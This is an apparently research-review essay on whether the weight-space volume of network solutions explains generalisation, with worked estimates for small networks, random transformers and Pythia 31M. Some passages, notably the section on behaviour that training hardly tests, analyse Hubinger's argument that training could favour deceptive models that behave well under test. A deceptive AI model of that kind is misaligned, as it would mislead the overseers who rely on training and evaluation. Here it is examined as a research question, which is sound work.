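In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to networks with ordinary continuous weights. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy. Entropy is then the logarithm of the volume occupied by networks with a given training loss and test score. They estimated it by combining Wang-Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving atoms. Their largest networks had about a million weights, and as Pakman and colleagues note, their training sets were far larger than guess and check could handle.

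The four tasks were an arithmetic problem, a table of real-world data, image recognition and a language task. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume generally did at least as well on test data as those found by SGD. On MNIST, their test accuracy was about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. Both figures are low for MNIST, where small networks trained on the full dataset exceed 97%.

The language task has little bearing on language models. It used TransPolymer, a transformer pretrained on strings of symbols that describe polymers. Yang and colleagues froze the transformer and sampled only the weights of a small network that predicts a property of the polymer from the transformer's output. The result therefore concerns the volume of solutions in a small network with fixed inputs, not in the transformer.

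If typical low-loss networks generalise better than those SGD finds, that supports the claim that good solutions fill most of the low-loss volume, and volume is enough to explain good generalisation. It also means that SGD does not sample networks in proportion to volume, since its networks would then generalise as well as typical ones.

Yang and colleagues also found that high-volume networks had a greater advantage when they were narrow. In one task, the advantage had disappeared at a width of 1,000 units. Large language models have hidden layers many times wider than that. If the trend continued, SGD would do better than the typical low-loss network at those widths, but a vanishing advantage might equally mean that the two methods had become alike.

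### Does more data close the gap?

Peleg and Hein found that SGD generalised better than randomly sampled networks with at most 128 training images, while Yang and colleagues found that typical networks matched or beat SGD with much more data. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the larger two falling between the sizes used in the earlier studies. The images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

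Their base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and about 76,000 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, which added only 324 weights, and a wider version had 128 hidden units and about 152,000 weights. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to weights that must be −1 or 1, so for the comparison they trained with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous version of each weight, updates it, and uses only its sign when the network runs. They used Adam, with gradients from either the full training set (full-batch) or small batches.

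On MNIST, the typical base network that fitted all its training images scored 28.5% on the test set when there were 30 training images, 66.6% when there were 300, and 75.0% when there were 600. Networks trained with full-batch gradients scored 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The gap also fell overall in the other five cases, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data grow.

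But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. The error ratio (the typical random network's error rate divided by the trained network's) avoids this problem. The table gives both measures for full-batch training, with the ratios calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset and network | Gap in points with 30, 300 and 600 images | Error ratio with 30, 300 and 600 images |
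|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.6 |

The ratio ended higher than it began for all three networks on MNIST and lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The two methods converge in accuracy on both datasets, but in relative error only on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the gradient-trained networks' error was a smaller fraction of the randomly sampled networks' error with 600 images than with 30.

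Full-batch training is the better comparison here because random sampling looks better when the optimizer performs poorly, as in the dispute over starting weights. Small-batch training would have made the case for convergence look stronger. For the base network on MNIST, the gap between random sampling and small-batch training fell from 27.4 points to 6.7, and the error ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, partly because small batches worked less well. With 600 images, small-batch training averaged 81.7% and varied by about four points between runs, while full-batch training averaged 88.5% and varied by half a point.

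Neither measure shows how rare the trained networks are among all those that fit. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of fitting networks at a given test accuracy falls more steeply away from its peak as the training set grows. If the logarithm of that number falls with the square of the distance from the peak, then cutting the accuracy gap from 30.2 points to 13.5 makes networks as good as the trained ones less rare, relative to typical ones, only if the curve becomes less than five times as steep. Otherwise they become rarer, and the density term grows even as the accuracy gap shrinks. The published curves can't show which happens, because they cover only ten points of test accuracy around the peak, and the trained network's accuracy lies outside that range in 15 of the 18 comparisons with full-batch training.

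Mingard and colleagues found a close match on 10,000 digits, which favours convergence, but their task was easier, with only two classes, and their result relied on the infinite-width approximation.

Pakman and colleagues disagree with Peleg and Hein on width. Doubling the hidden layer's width raised the accuracy of the typical random network in five of six cases, by about 1.5 points on average over all six. Networks trained with full batches gained about the same. Greater depth helped random networks in three cases and hurt them in three. The width result might differ from Peleg and Hein's because of the larger training sets, the ten classes or the binary weights. Pakman and colleagues think the effect of width depends on the particular networks and datasets.

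### A case where width provably hurts

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler setting, matrix factorisation, which represents a matrix (a table of numbers) as a product of smaller or simpler matrices. A typical task is to recover a whole matrix from partial information about it. Width is the inner dimension of the product, and depth is the number of matrices multiplied together. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows, and their experiments confirmed this. To their knowledge, this is the first standard model in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

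A two-by-two matrix illustrates the role of width. Suppose three of its entries are known to be 1, and the true matrix has rank one, meaning that one row is a multiple of the other. The missing entry must then be 1. A product of width one always has rank one, so any random product that matches the three known entries also gets the fourth right. In a very wide product, each entry is the sum of many independent random terms, and the four entries are nearly independent of one another. Even after matching the three known entries, guess and check therefore fills the fourth with a random number centred on zero. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find a low-rank matrix even when the product is wide, so it can still recover the 1.

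Depth has the opposite effect on products of random matrices. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until a single direction dominates. A long product of fixed width is therefore close to rank one, which suits a low-rank target.

These theorems don't show that guess and check must fail in wide networks generally. The row and column numbers of a matrix are arbitrary labels, so they give an untrained wide model no information about which rows are similar. Images can resemble each other pixel by pixel, and an infinitely wide network can use that resemblance to generalise on handwritten digits. Text is an intermediate case. Words enter a language model as arbitrary index numbers, each linked to a vector that is random before training, so the model has to learn which words are alike. But the same words recur in different passages, and even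 an untrained network can respond to that overlap.

### More data changes which solutions are large

All these experiments examine what a typical solution looks like for a given training set. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan and colleagues studied how the volumes of particular solutions change as the training set grows. They moved away from each trained network in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a cutoff, usually 0.1. From these distances, they estimated the volume around the network.

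Fan and colleagues compared a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on all 60,000, including those 60. Both fit the 60 images, but their test accuracies were about 68% and 98%. When the researchers measured loss on only the 60 images, the less accurate network had by far the larger basin volume. This suggests that good solutions exist even when data are scarce, but they occupy relatively little volume, which may be why training doesn't find them.

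Adding images reverses this order. The network trained on 60 images gets many of the added images wrong, so its loss rises above the cutoff and its low-loss region disappears. The region around the better network also shrinks, but it remains and becomes large compared with the other remaining regions. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the solution that training found for a given amount of data had more volume than the solutions found with larger datasets, which agrees with the volume hypothesis. Networks trained to fit additional wrong labels had even smaller volumes.

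For the image tasks, the largest distance one could move before the loss passed the cutoff was roughly proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training images and α is negative. For a fully connected network on MNIST, α was about −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced the distance by a factor of 3.6. That network has about 235,000 weights, and shrinking by that factor in every dimension would reduce the volume by a factor with about 129,000 digits. A convolutional network, which did better with little data, had an α of only −0.09. These exponents depend heavily on the loss cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01, the fully connected network's α was −0.26.

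The pattern did not hold on two non-image tasks, modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and classifying points arranged in a spiral. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those found with larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many such small regions may exist and together hold more volume than the few large ones. They add that the differences were comparable to the variation between runs. The suggestion about many small regions is reasonable, but it means that measuring single regions cannot refute the volume hypothesis, because one can always suppose that enough other regions exist.

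Results on grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, raise the same issue. In Fan and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiments, the volume around the network shrank steadily as training went on and test accuracy improved. Yet *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-volume networks have an even clearer advantage under grokking than in the earlier work by Yang and colleagues. The paper compares training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it turns to glass. On this account, gradient descent lowers the loss too fast and gets stuck in solutions that don't generalise. Both findings could be right if solutions that generalise have little volume individually but a great deal collectively. The two groups also measured volume differently, so the conflict may come from their methods.

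### Extrapolating to billions of weights

If these trends continued, more data would bring the accuracy of typical random solutions closer to that of trained ones. More width would probably increase the trained solutions' advantage, as it did for Peleg and Hein and in the matrix theorems, although Pakman and colleagues saw no such effect. More depth could increase or reduce that advantage. Developers of large language models increase data, width and depth together, and none of the experiments varied all three jointly over a wide enough range to show the net effect.

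Even the trend with data alone gives opposite predictions depending on whether one compares random sampling with gradient descent by the gap in their accuracies or the ratio of their errors. Both measures can be calculated from the same four accuracy figures for Pakman and colleagues' base network on MNIST, with full-batch training, at 30 and 600 images. A straight line through the two accuracy gaps, plotted against the logarithm of the number of images, reaches zero at about 6,800 images, so random sampling would match gradient descent at about a tenth of the size of MNIST. If the error ratio instead kept growing at the same rate for each tenfold increase in data, random sampling's error would be about 11 times gradient descent's after a trillion examples, the scale of a language model.

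Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 127 weights for every training image, even with 600 images, whereas large language models usually train on more tokens than they have weights. Language models also don't fit all of those tokens, so any comparison with random networks would need a loss cutoff. Typical networks at a loose cutoff could be much worse than the trained model, while a strict enough cutoff would leave hardly any alternatives. Fan and colleagues say that their method is not suited to models that generalise well despite a high loss, and that they don't know whether language modelling shows the same relation between volume and data.

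## Are randomly initialised transformers biased toward simple functions?

Volume can explain generalisation only if the prior P(f) gives enough weight to functions that generalise. This seems to hold in small networks, because random weights tend to produce simple functions and the patterns in real data are often fairly simple too. Randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, show a similar tendency on toy problems. But a random transformer is useless as a language model, and nobody has sampled a competent one from the prior.

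### Why complex functions have little volume

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate this length, so researchers estimate it by compressing a list of the function's outputs. Writing K(f) for the estimate, Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

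The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the distribution of weights, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

The bound holds because a function that random weights often produce must have a short description. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more, so ten bits are enough to identify any of them in a list ranked by probability. A program that generates the list needs only the architecture and the weight distribution, and the constant b accounts for the program's length. In general, a function with probability 2^−k can be described in about k bits plus a fixed number, so a function that needs many more bits than that must be rarer.

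This reasoning sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. A simple function can still have a tiny probability, and a network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias directly, using their small network for Boolean functions of seven inputs. In ten billion random draws, some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequent ones all had low complexity. If all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The function ranked r-th by frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in about 1% of draws. Extending this curve to the rarest function gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude in probability, but ten billion draws can reveal only about the top eight.

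### How strong the bias needs to be

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel and random draws spread evenly over all levels of complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^−0.9K, the functions at one level of complexity are together about a thousand times as likely as those 100 bits simpler.

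Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the prior. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its input. With starting weights of standard deviation 1 (before scaling by layer size), random draws covered the levels of complexity almost evenly. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks became chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grew from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most draws were complex. After training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, the chaotic networks did much worse on the other 64 when the target was simple. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse.

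Worse generalisation alone doesn't show that the prior is responsible, since larger starting weights also affect the optimizer. Peleg and Hein found that they hurt SGD even in a network where they made no difference to guess and check. The 2025 paper has better evidence in the form of a prediction:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. The last factor is the chance that such a function gets all m examples right. The formula predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, for both sizes of starting weights and for different targets and training set sizes. Mingard and colleagues could not repeat this calculation for the image tasks because they were too large.

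### Which components create the bias

The bias depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network and measured the complexity of their outputs over a grid of inputs in three ways, including how quickly the output fluctuates and how well it compresses. With the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, practically every random network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Network width had no effect on complexity.

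Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard spread, and residual connections, which let values skip a layer, bias transformers toward simple functions. But attention multiplies internal values together when it combines information from different positions in a text, and this multiplication biases transformers toward complex functions.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data, and using it with guess and check did not reproduce the good results of Chiang and colleagues. Finding random weights with low training loss is therefore not enough for good generalisation. A bias toward simplicity doesn't always help. On the harder versions of a modular arithmetic task, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on the test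 data, while some networks with a suitable bias toward complexity succeeded.

For transformers, they generated 100-token sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, always choosing the most probable token. The sequences compressed well, and changing the activation function altered their complexity much as it had in simpler networks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) had already reported that both untrained and pretrained GPT-2 generate simpler sequences than random choice would. These are weak tests of the prior over functions, because a model that repeats one token produces a very compressible sequence, which reveals little about how its predictions would change with the input.

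### Random transformers on strings of bits

A more direct test measures sensitivity, which is how often flipping a single input bit changes the network's yes or no answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports this for random transformers and LSTMs, using strings that were mostly 20 bits long. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the answer would change about half the time on average. When the weights came from a wide uniform or Gaussian distribution, the transformers were far below this, and also well below the LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

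They then trained transformers and LSTMs on tasks where only a few bits matter and 10% of the training labels are wrong. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs overfitted badly. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the prior explains such differences, and cite the earlier match between SGD and Bayesian sampling. But that match did not include transformers. Training in these experiments also began from the practical distribution, under which the two priors looked fairly similar, so the optimizer may have contributed much of the difference. The bias does not always protect transformers from noise either. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work that used the bias to construct datasets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy examples.

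Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that some functions have zero volume in a transformer's weight space once the input strings are long enough. At those lengths, almost every setting of the weights gives a function with some stable inputs, meaning inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Only about 63% of all Boolean functions have a stable input, so transformers are biased toward functions that do. The result rules out PARITY (is the number of 1s even?) and FIRST (is the first bit a 1?), which have no stable inputs, but not MAJORITY (are there more 1s than 0s?).

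| Function | Stable inputs | Volume for very long strings | Learned at moderate lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | None | Zero | No |
| FIRST | None | Zero | Yes |
| MAJORITY | Nearly all | Conjectured to be above zero | Yes |

FIRST shows that the theorem doesn't predict what transformers learn at ordinary lengths. The theorem assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact spread of the values. In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. For that case, Kövér and colleagues prove a stronger limit, that on long enough strings a transformer can confidently compute only constant functions. But for 12 layers and a typical ε of 0.00001, their bound on the effect of a single flip becomes small only at around 10^60 tokens, ignoring a constant factor.

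PARITY also shows that a short description doesn't guarantee a large volume. A one-line program can compute it, yet random transformers almost never do. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hahn and Rofin that sensitive functions sit at sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Hubinger argues that training may favour deceptive models because they take fewer bits to specify. His argument requires the number of bits to be a good guide to volume in transformers, which it isn't for PARITY.

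### What random draws reveal about competent models

An untrained language model gives roughly the same probability to most tokens. GPT-2 scores each of its roughly 50,000 tokens by multiplying 768 internal values, typically of size 1, by the 768 numbers assigned to that token and adding up the products. Those numbers start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √768, or 0.55. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so most tokens get a probability within about a factor of two of 1/50,000, and even the highest-scoring token gets about ten times 1/50,000, or 0.02%.

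Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, report the apparent opposite, that untrained transformers have extreme preferences for certain tokens. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the same token scored highest on 4% to 10% of random inputs, depending on the random start and the input length. This happens because the activation function pushes the internal values for different inputs toward a common direction, and attention strengthens the effect. But they counted only how often a token came first, and a token can come first on many inputs even if the model gives it a probability of just 0.02% each time. The preference was also much weaker in a small model built like Meta's LLaMA-2, where no token came first on more than 0.09% of inputs.

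Suppose a competent model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 20, as a geometric average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, it gives the actual text about 10^3,400 times the probability that a uniform model does. Under a Bayesian posterior that weights networks by how well they predict the text, such models could outweigh typical random ones even if only one draw in 10^3,390 produced one. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so the posterior can consist almost entirely of networks that no feasible random sample would include. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a volume for a small language model, Pythia 31M, but they start from its trained weights because random draws would never land near them.

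A simple inequality shows why typical draws reveal so little about these networks. Let A be some property that most random networks have, such as low sensitivity. Then

P(not A | fits the data) ≤ P(not A) / P(fits the data)

If one random network in a million lacks A and one in a thousand fits the data, at most 0.1% of the networks that fit can lack A. If only one in 10^3,400 fits, the inequality gives no useful limit, and drawing a billion times as many networks would not change that. Every network that fits could lack A, even though virtually every random network has it.

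Some conclusions do carry over. Kövér and colleagues note that a set of weights with exactly zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, although their theorem applies only to extremely long inputs. The simplicity-bias bound covers rare functions as well as common ones, so a very complex function cannot have a large volume. But any competent language model has to encode a lot about vocabulary, grammar and facts, so the bound sets a low ceiling on volume for all such models and doesn't determine which of two has more. Random draws usually lie close to the bound, but a particular competent model could lie far below it.

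Typical draws also matter more directly, because training starts from one. Li and colleagues could still detect the initial token preferences after extensive training, well enough to tell apart models that differed only in their random start. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) links smaller starting weights to a preference for reasoning. Both effects depend on where the optimizer starts, so they concern P_OPT(f|S) and cannot show that volume decides the outcome. Teney and colleagues point out that complex functions need finely adjusted weights, which random sampling would almost never hit but gradient descent can reach. If competent language models need such weights, the density term could be very large.

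### Fixed features and learned features

The Gaussian process can assign probabilities to functions too rare to find by sampling, but it leaves out feature learning, which is probably essential to language models. A network's features are the quantities its hidden layers compute from the input, such as whether an image contains an edge or whether a word is a noun. With infinitely many hidden units, fitting the data requires almost no change in any single unit, so the features stay as random as they were before training.

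This is why the training data cannot change the kernel K, the model's measure of similarity. Suppose the training text has the same continuations after "cat" and "dog" in a thousand contexts. An ordinary network can move its internal representations of the two words closer together, so that what it learns about cats in a new context carries over to dogs. In the Gaussian process, those matching continuations don't increase the influence of a "cat" example on a prediction about "dog". The model can still use any overlap between passages that its kernel already captures.

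Large language models learn features. Infinitely wide networks can too, since Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2020 that features keep changing at any width if one scales the starting weights and step sizes differently. A finite network's Bayesian posterior can also include learned features, because conditioning on the data selects the random draws whose hidden layers suit the task. So the volume hypothesis could still be true of language models even if the Gaussian process fails to describe them. Researchers would lose only their most convenient way of calculating the posterior.

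Mingard and colleagues argue that width is unimportant for explaining why networks generalise at all, because the Gaussian process closely matched SGD on their small Boolean network. That task has only 128 possible inputs, though, and probably gives learned features little to add. They treat what makes one good network better than another as a separate question. On that question, they think SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. The choice between two capable language models, one honest and one deceptive, is closer to this second question.

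## Does a single pass over the data leave anything for volume to decide?

Most experiments on small networks use a fixed training set, and a network counts as a solution once it makes no errors on that set. Language models learn mainly through pretraining, by predicting each next token of a huge body of text. They see most of that text only once, and their loss never comes close to zero. Volume can then decide only between models that predict the training text almost equally well. It could still influence how a model behaves in rare or novel situations, because that behaviour hardly affects the loss.

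### Definitions that no longer work

Guess and check needs networks that fit every training example, but a model with 31 million weights cannot memorise 300 billion tokens of partly unpredictable text. The posterior therefore has to depend on how well each network fits the text.

The distinction between training and test performance also mostly disappears. In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch measures performance on new text. If the loss is low, the model's success on more text from the same source needs no separate explanation. The open questions are how training got the loss so low and how the model behaves on text unlike its training data.

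Mingard and colleagues' runs also had a natural stopping point, the first epoch without training errors. Language model developers usually choose the number of tokens in advance and lower the learning rate as the run nears its end. The loss would keep falling with more fresh text, so the final model depends partly on how many tokens they chose.

"One pass" is approximate. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of research language models on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text. The full collection has 334 billion tokens, so training didn't cover all of it. But removing near-duplicate documents shrinks the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so a single pass still repeats a good deal of text.

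### Weighing volume against loss

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the standard alternative to demanding zero errors, which is to weight each network by the probability it gives to the training data. For text, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A model with an average loss of ℓ nats per token therefore gives n tokens a probability of exp(−nℓ). (A nat is a unit of log probability. One nat is a factor of e, about 2.72.)

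Let A and B be two kinds of network, and suppose for simplicity that all networks of one kind have the same loss. Then

log [P(A|data)/P(B|data)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] − n × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

Suppose kind A has e^1000 times the volume of kind B, but its loss is higher by a millionth of a nat per token. After a billion tokens, the loss difference adds up to 1,000 nats, which cancels A's advantage in volume, so the two kinds are equally likely. After two billion, B is e^1000 times as likely as A.

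This is the posterior, and real training may differ from it. Scherlis and Belrose split the optimizer's odds into volume and density only for networks with similarly low training loss, because any working optimizer is strongly biased towards lower loss. The likelihood form accounts for that bias separately, so the density term contains only the optimizer's other biases. The weak version of the hypothesis now requires this reduced density term to be smaller than the volume term.

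### The price of Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose measure how far the weights can move before the predictions change, and use this to estimate that a random draw would land near the trained Pythia 31M with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 829 million nats (360 million × 2.303).

*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) gives the final checkpoint as step 143,000, with 2,097,152 tokens per step, for a total of 299,892,736,000 training tokens. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) reports that this model trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, so it did not complete one pass.

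Dividing 829 million nats by 299.9 billion tokens gives 0.0028 nats per token. A model's loss falls by that much when the probability of each correct token rises by 0.28%, for example from 5% to 5.014%. No set of networks can have a volume above 1, so volume can give an alternative to Pythia 31M an advantage of at most 829 million nats. An alternative whose loss is more than 0.0028 nats per token higher is therefore less probable under the posterior, even if it fills almost all of parameter space.

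A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while one that gives the correct token a probability of one in 20 has a loss of 3.0. The difference of 7.8 nats per token would offset 829 million nats of lost volume in about 106 million tokens, or 51 of the 143,000 steps.

The estimate is rough, but its known flaws don't change this conclusion. Scherlis and Belrose's method gives a lower bound on volume, so the true negative log volume may be smaller. Their neighbourhood also includes every network whose predictions differ from Pythia's by less than 0.01 nats per token on average. Over 300 billion tokens, that allows differences of up to 3 billion nats, several times the negative log volume, so a fair comparison needs a tighter cutoff. If the loss is quadratic around its minimum, a typical posterior sample has an excess loss of N/2n per token,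 where N is the number of weights and n is the number of training tokens. Here that is about 0.00005 nats. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume is roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power N/2. Tightening the cutoff to 0.00005 would therefore add about 82 million nats to the negative log volume, raising it to 0.0030 nats per token.

The number of tokens per weight matters much more. Pythia 31M trained on about 9,700 tokens per weight, and its negative log volume was about 27 nats per weight. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and trained on the same number of tokens, which is only 25 per weight. If its negative log volume were also 27 nats per weight, that would be 1.07 nats per token. The true figure is probably lower, because the estimated volume of Pythia 31M kept shrinking as it trained on more text. At 1.07 nats per token, a 1% difference in log volume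 between two such models would offset a loss difference of 0.011 nats per token, compared with 0.00003 for Pythia 31M. The losses of two large models trained on relatively little text can therefore differ by much more and still count as "almost equal" than those of two small models trained on a great deal.

### Do transformers make this trade?

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off on transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a linear rule from a fixed list, and the model had to infer the rule from the earlier examples to predict the next answer. A general strategy works for any linear rule, while a specialised strategy assumes that the rule is on the list. The specialised strategy therefore has a lower training loss but does badly on other rules.

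According to the theory they use, the log odds of the general strategy over the specialised one are approximately

(λ_specialised − λ_general) × log n − n × (ℓ_general − ℓ_specialised)

where n is the number of training samples and λ is the local learning coefficient, which says how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the loss cutoff is lowered. The cutoff that matters falls as data accumulate, which is why volume contributes a term in log n. But the loss term grows in proportion to n and eventually wins. If the coefficients differ by 1,000 and the losses by 0.001 nats per sample, the general strategy stays ahead until about 17 million samples.

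With lists of 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first approached the general strategy and then switched to the specialised one. The estimated coefficient of the specialised networks rose with the length of the list and overtook that of the general ones at about the length where this switch first appeared. With 362 rules or more, however, the transformers never switched, although the theory predicts that they eventually would. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference.

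*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar formula to three tasks of this kind. With only three adjustable constants per task, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely throughout training. The paper measured simplicity by compressing the code and data that describe each strategy, so the result supports a trade-off between loss and simplicity but does not show that volume causes it.

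In their formula, evidence grows with N^(1−α), where N is the number of training steps and α is positive. If α were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would give only ten times as much evidence. The figure of 0.0028 nats assumes that every token counts in full. If tokens count for less in practice, volume could outweigh larger differences in loss than calculated. The learning rate and batch size may also affect this balance. But the penalty for complexity fell as Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformers' layers. If that trend continued, simplicity would count for less in large models.

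### Behaviour that the training text hardly tests

Suppose two models predict ordinary text equally well and differ only in a situation that comes up once in every billion tokens, or 300 times in 300 billion. If one model has a loss one nat higher each time, the data favour the other by 300 nats in total. A volume advantage of 301 nats for the worse model would outweigh that, and 301 nats is less than a millionth of the negative log of Pythia 31M's basin volume. If the situation never comes up, the loss difference is zero however long training lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has the same consequence, because the predicted time before a model switches strategies grows without limit as the loss gap approaches zero.

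Arguments about deceptive models rely on ties of this sort, since a deceptive model behaves well on everything that training tests. The larger of Hubinger's two examples was an advantage of 10,000 bits, or about 6,900 nats. Volume could produce that advantage if honest and deceptive models had exactly the same loss.

But an exact tie is unlikely, because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. If planning a deception used up capacity and made a model worse at predicting text by a ten-millionth of a nat per token, its total loss over 300 billion tokens would be 30,000 nats higher, more than four times the advantage in Hubinger's example. If honest models were worse by a similar amount, the difference would favour deception. It would be hard to tell which applies. If two models' losses typically differ by 0.1 nats per token, just reducing the sampling error to a ten-millionth of a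 nat would take about a trillion tokens of test text.

The training text can also constrain behaviour in situations it doesn't contain. A model responds to a new situation using what it learned from familiar ones, and some responses follow more easily from that than others. The relevant volumes are those among networks that already predict ordinary text well, and these could differ greatly from the volumes among random networks. Counting the goals a deceptive model could have doesn't measure these volumes.

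The most serious problem for the argument is that a tie in loss removes the likelihood term but leaves the optimizer's other biases. A tie therefore allows volume to decide the outcome but doesn't show that it does, because volume must still outweigh those biases. The available evidence on this point is weakest for unfamiliar inputs, such as the degraded photographs in the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues.

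### What changes when data repeat

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) made an early comparison of one-pass and repeated training. They generated about six million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. One network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 of them, while another with the same design trained once on each of five million. Until the first network's training error fell to 1%, the two assigned similar probabilities, on average, to the correct labels of test images. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two kinds of training often gave results within 3% of each other.

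This makes it more plausible that findings from repeated training apply to a single pass, at least up to the point where the network has nearly fitted its data. But similar average performance doesn't mean the networks computed similar functions, and their test losses differed sharply. Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation of generalisation that doesn't mention volume. They argue that the architectures that generalise well from limited data are those that learn quickly from fresh data. For example, a convolutional network learned faster than a fully connected one when every image was new, and it also generalised better after both had fitted the same 50,000 images.

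Repeating data seems to change the effect of gradient noise. Small batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, and Smith and Le proposed that this noise pushes training toward broad minima, which have more volume. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether the noise helps in a single pass over the data. They trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, on web text. When they repeated a sample of about 100 million tokens, runs with smaller batches eventually reached a lower test loss. When every batch was new, larger batches gave a lower loss at every step count.

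In the one-pass setting, Vyas and colleagues switched some runs from batches of 64 sequences to batches of 512. The loss soon followed the curve of runs that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. At equal loss, the switched models' predictions were about as close to those of a large-batch model as the predictions of two large-batch models with different random starts were to each other. The noise from small batches therefore seems to have little lasting effect on which function a single pass finds. If small networks favour large volumes because of this noise, language model pretraining may lack that mechanism. Volume could still affect the outcome through the random starting weights. The study also compared predictions only on ordinary text, where differences in rare behaviours would hardly show.

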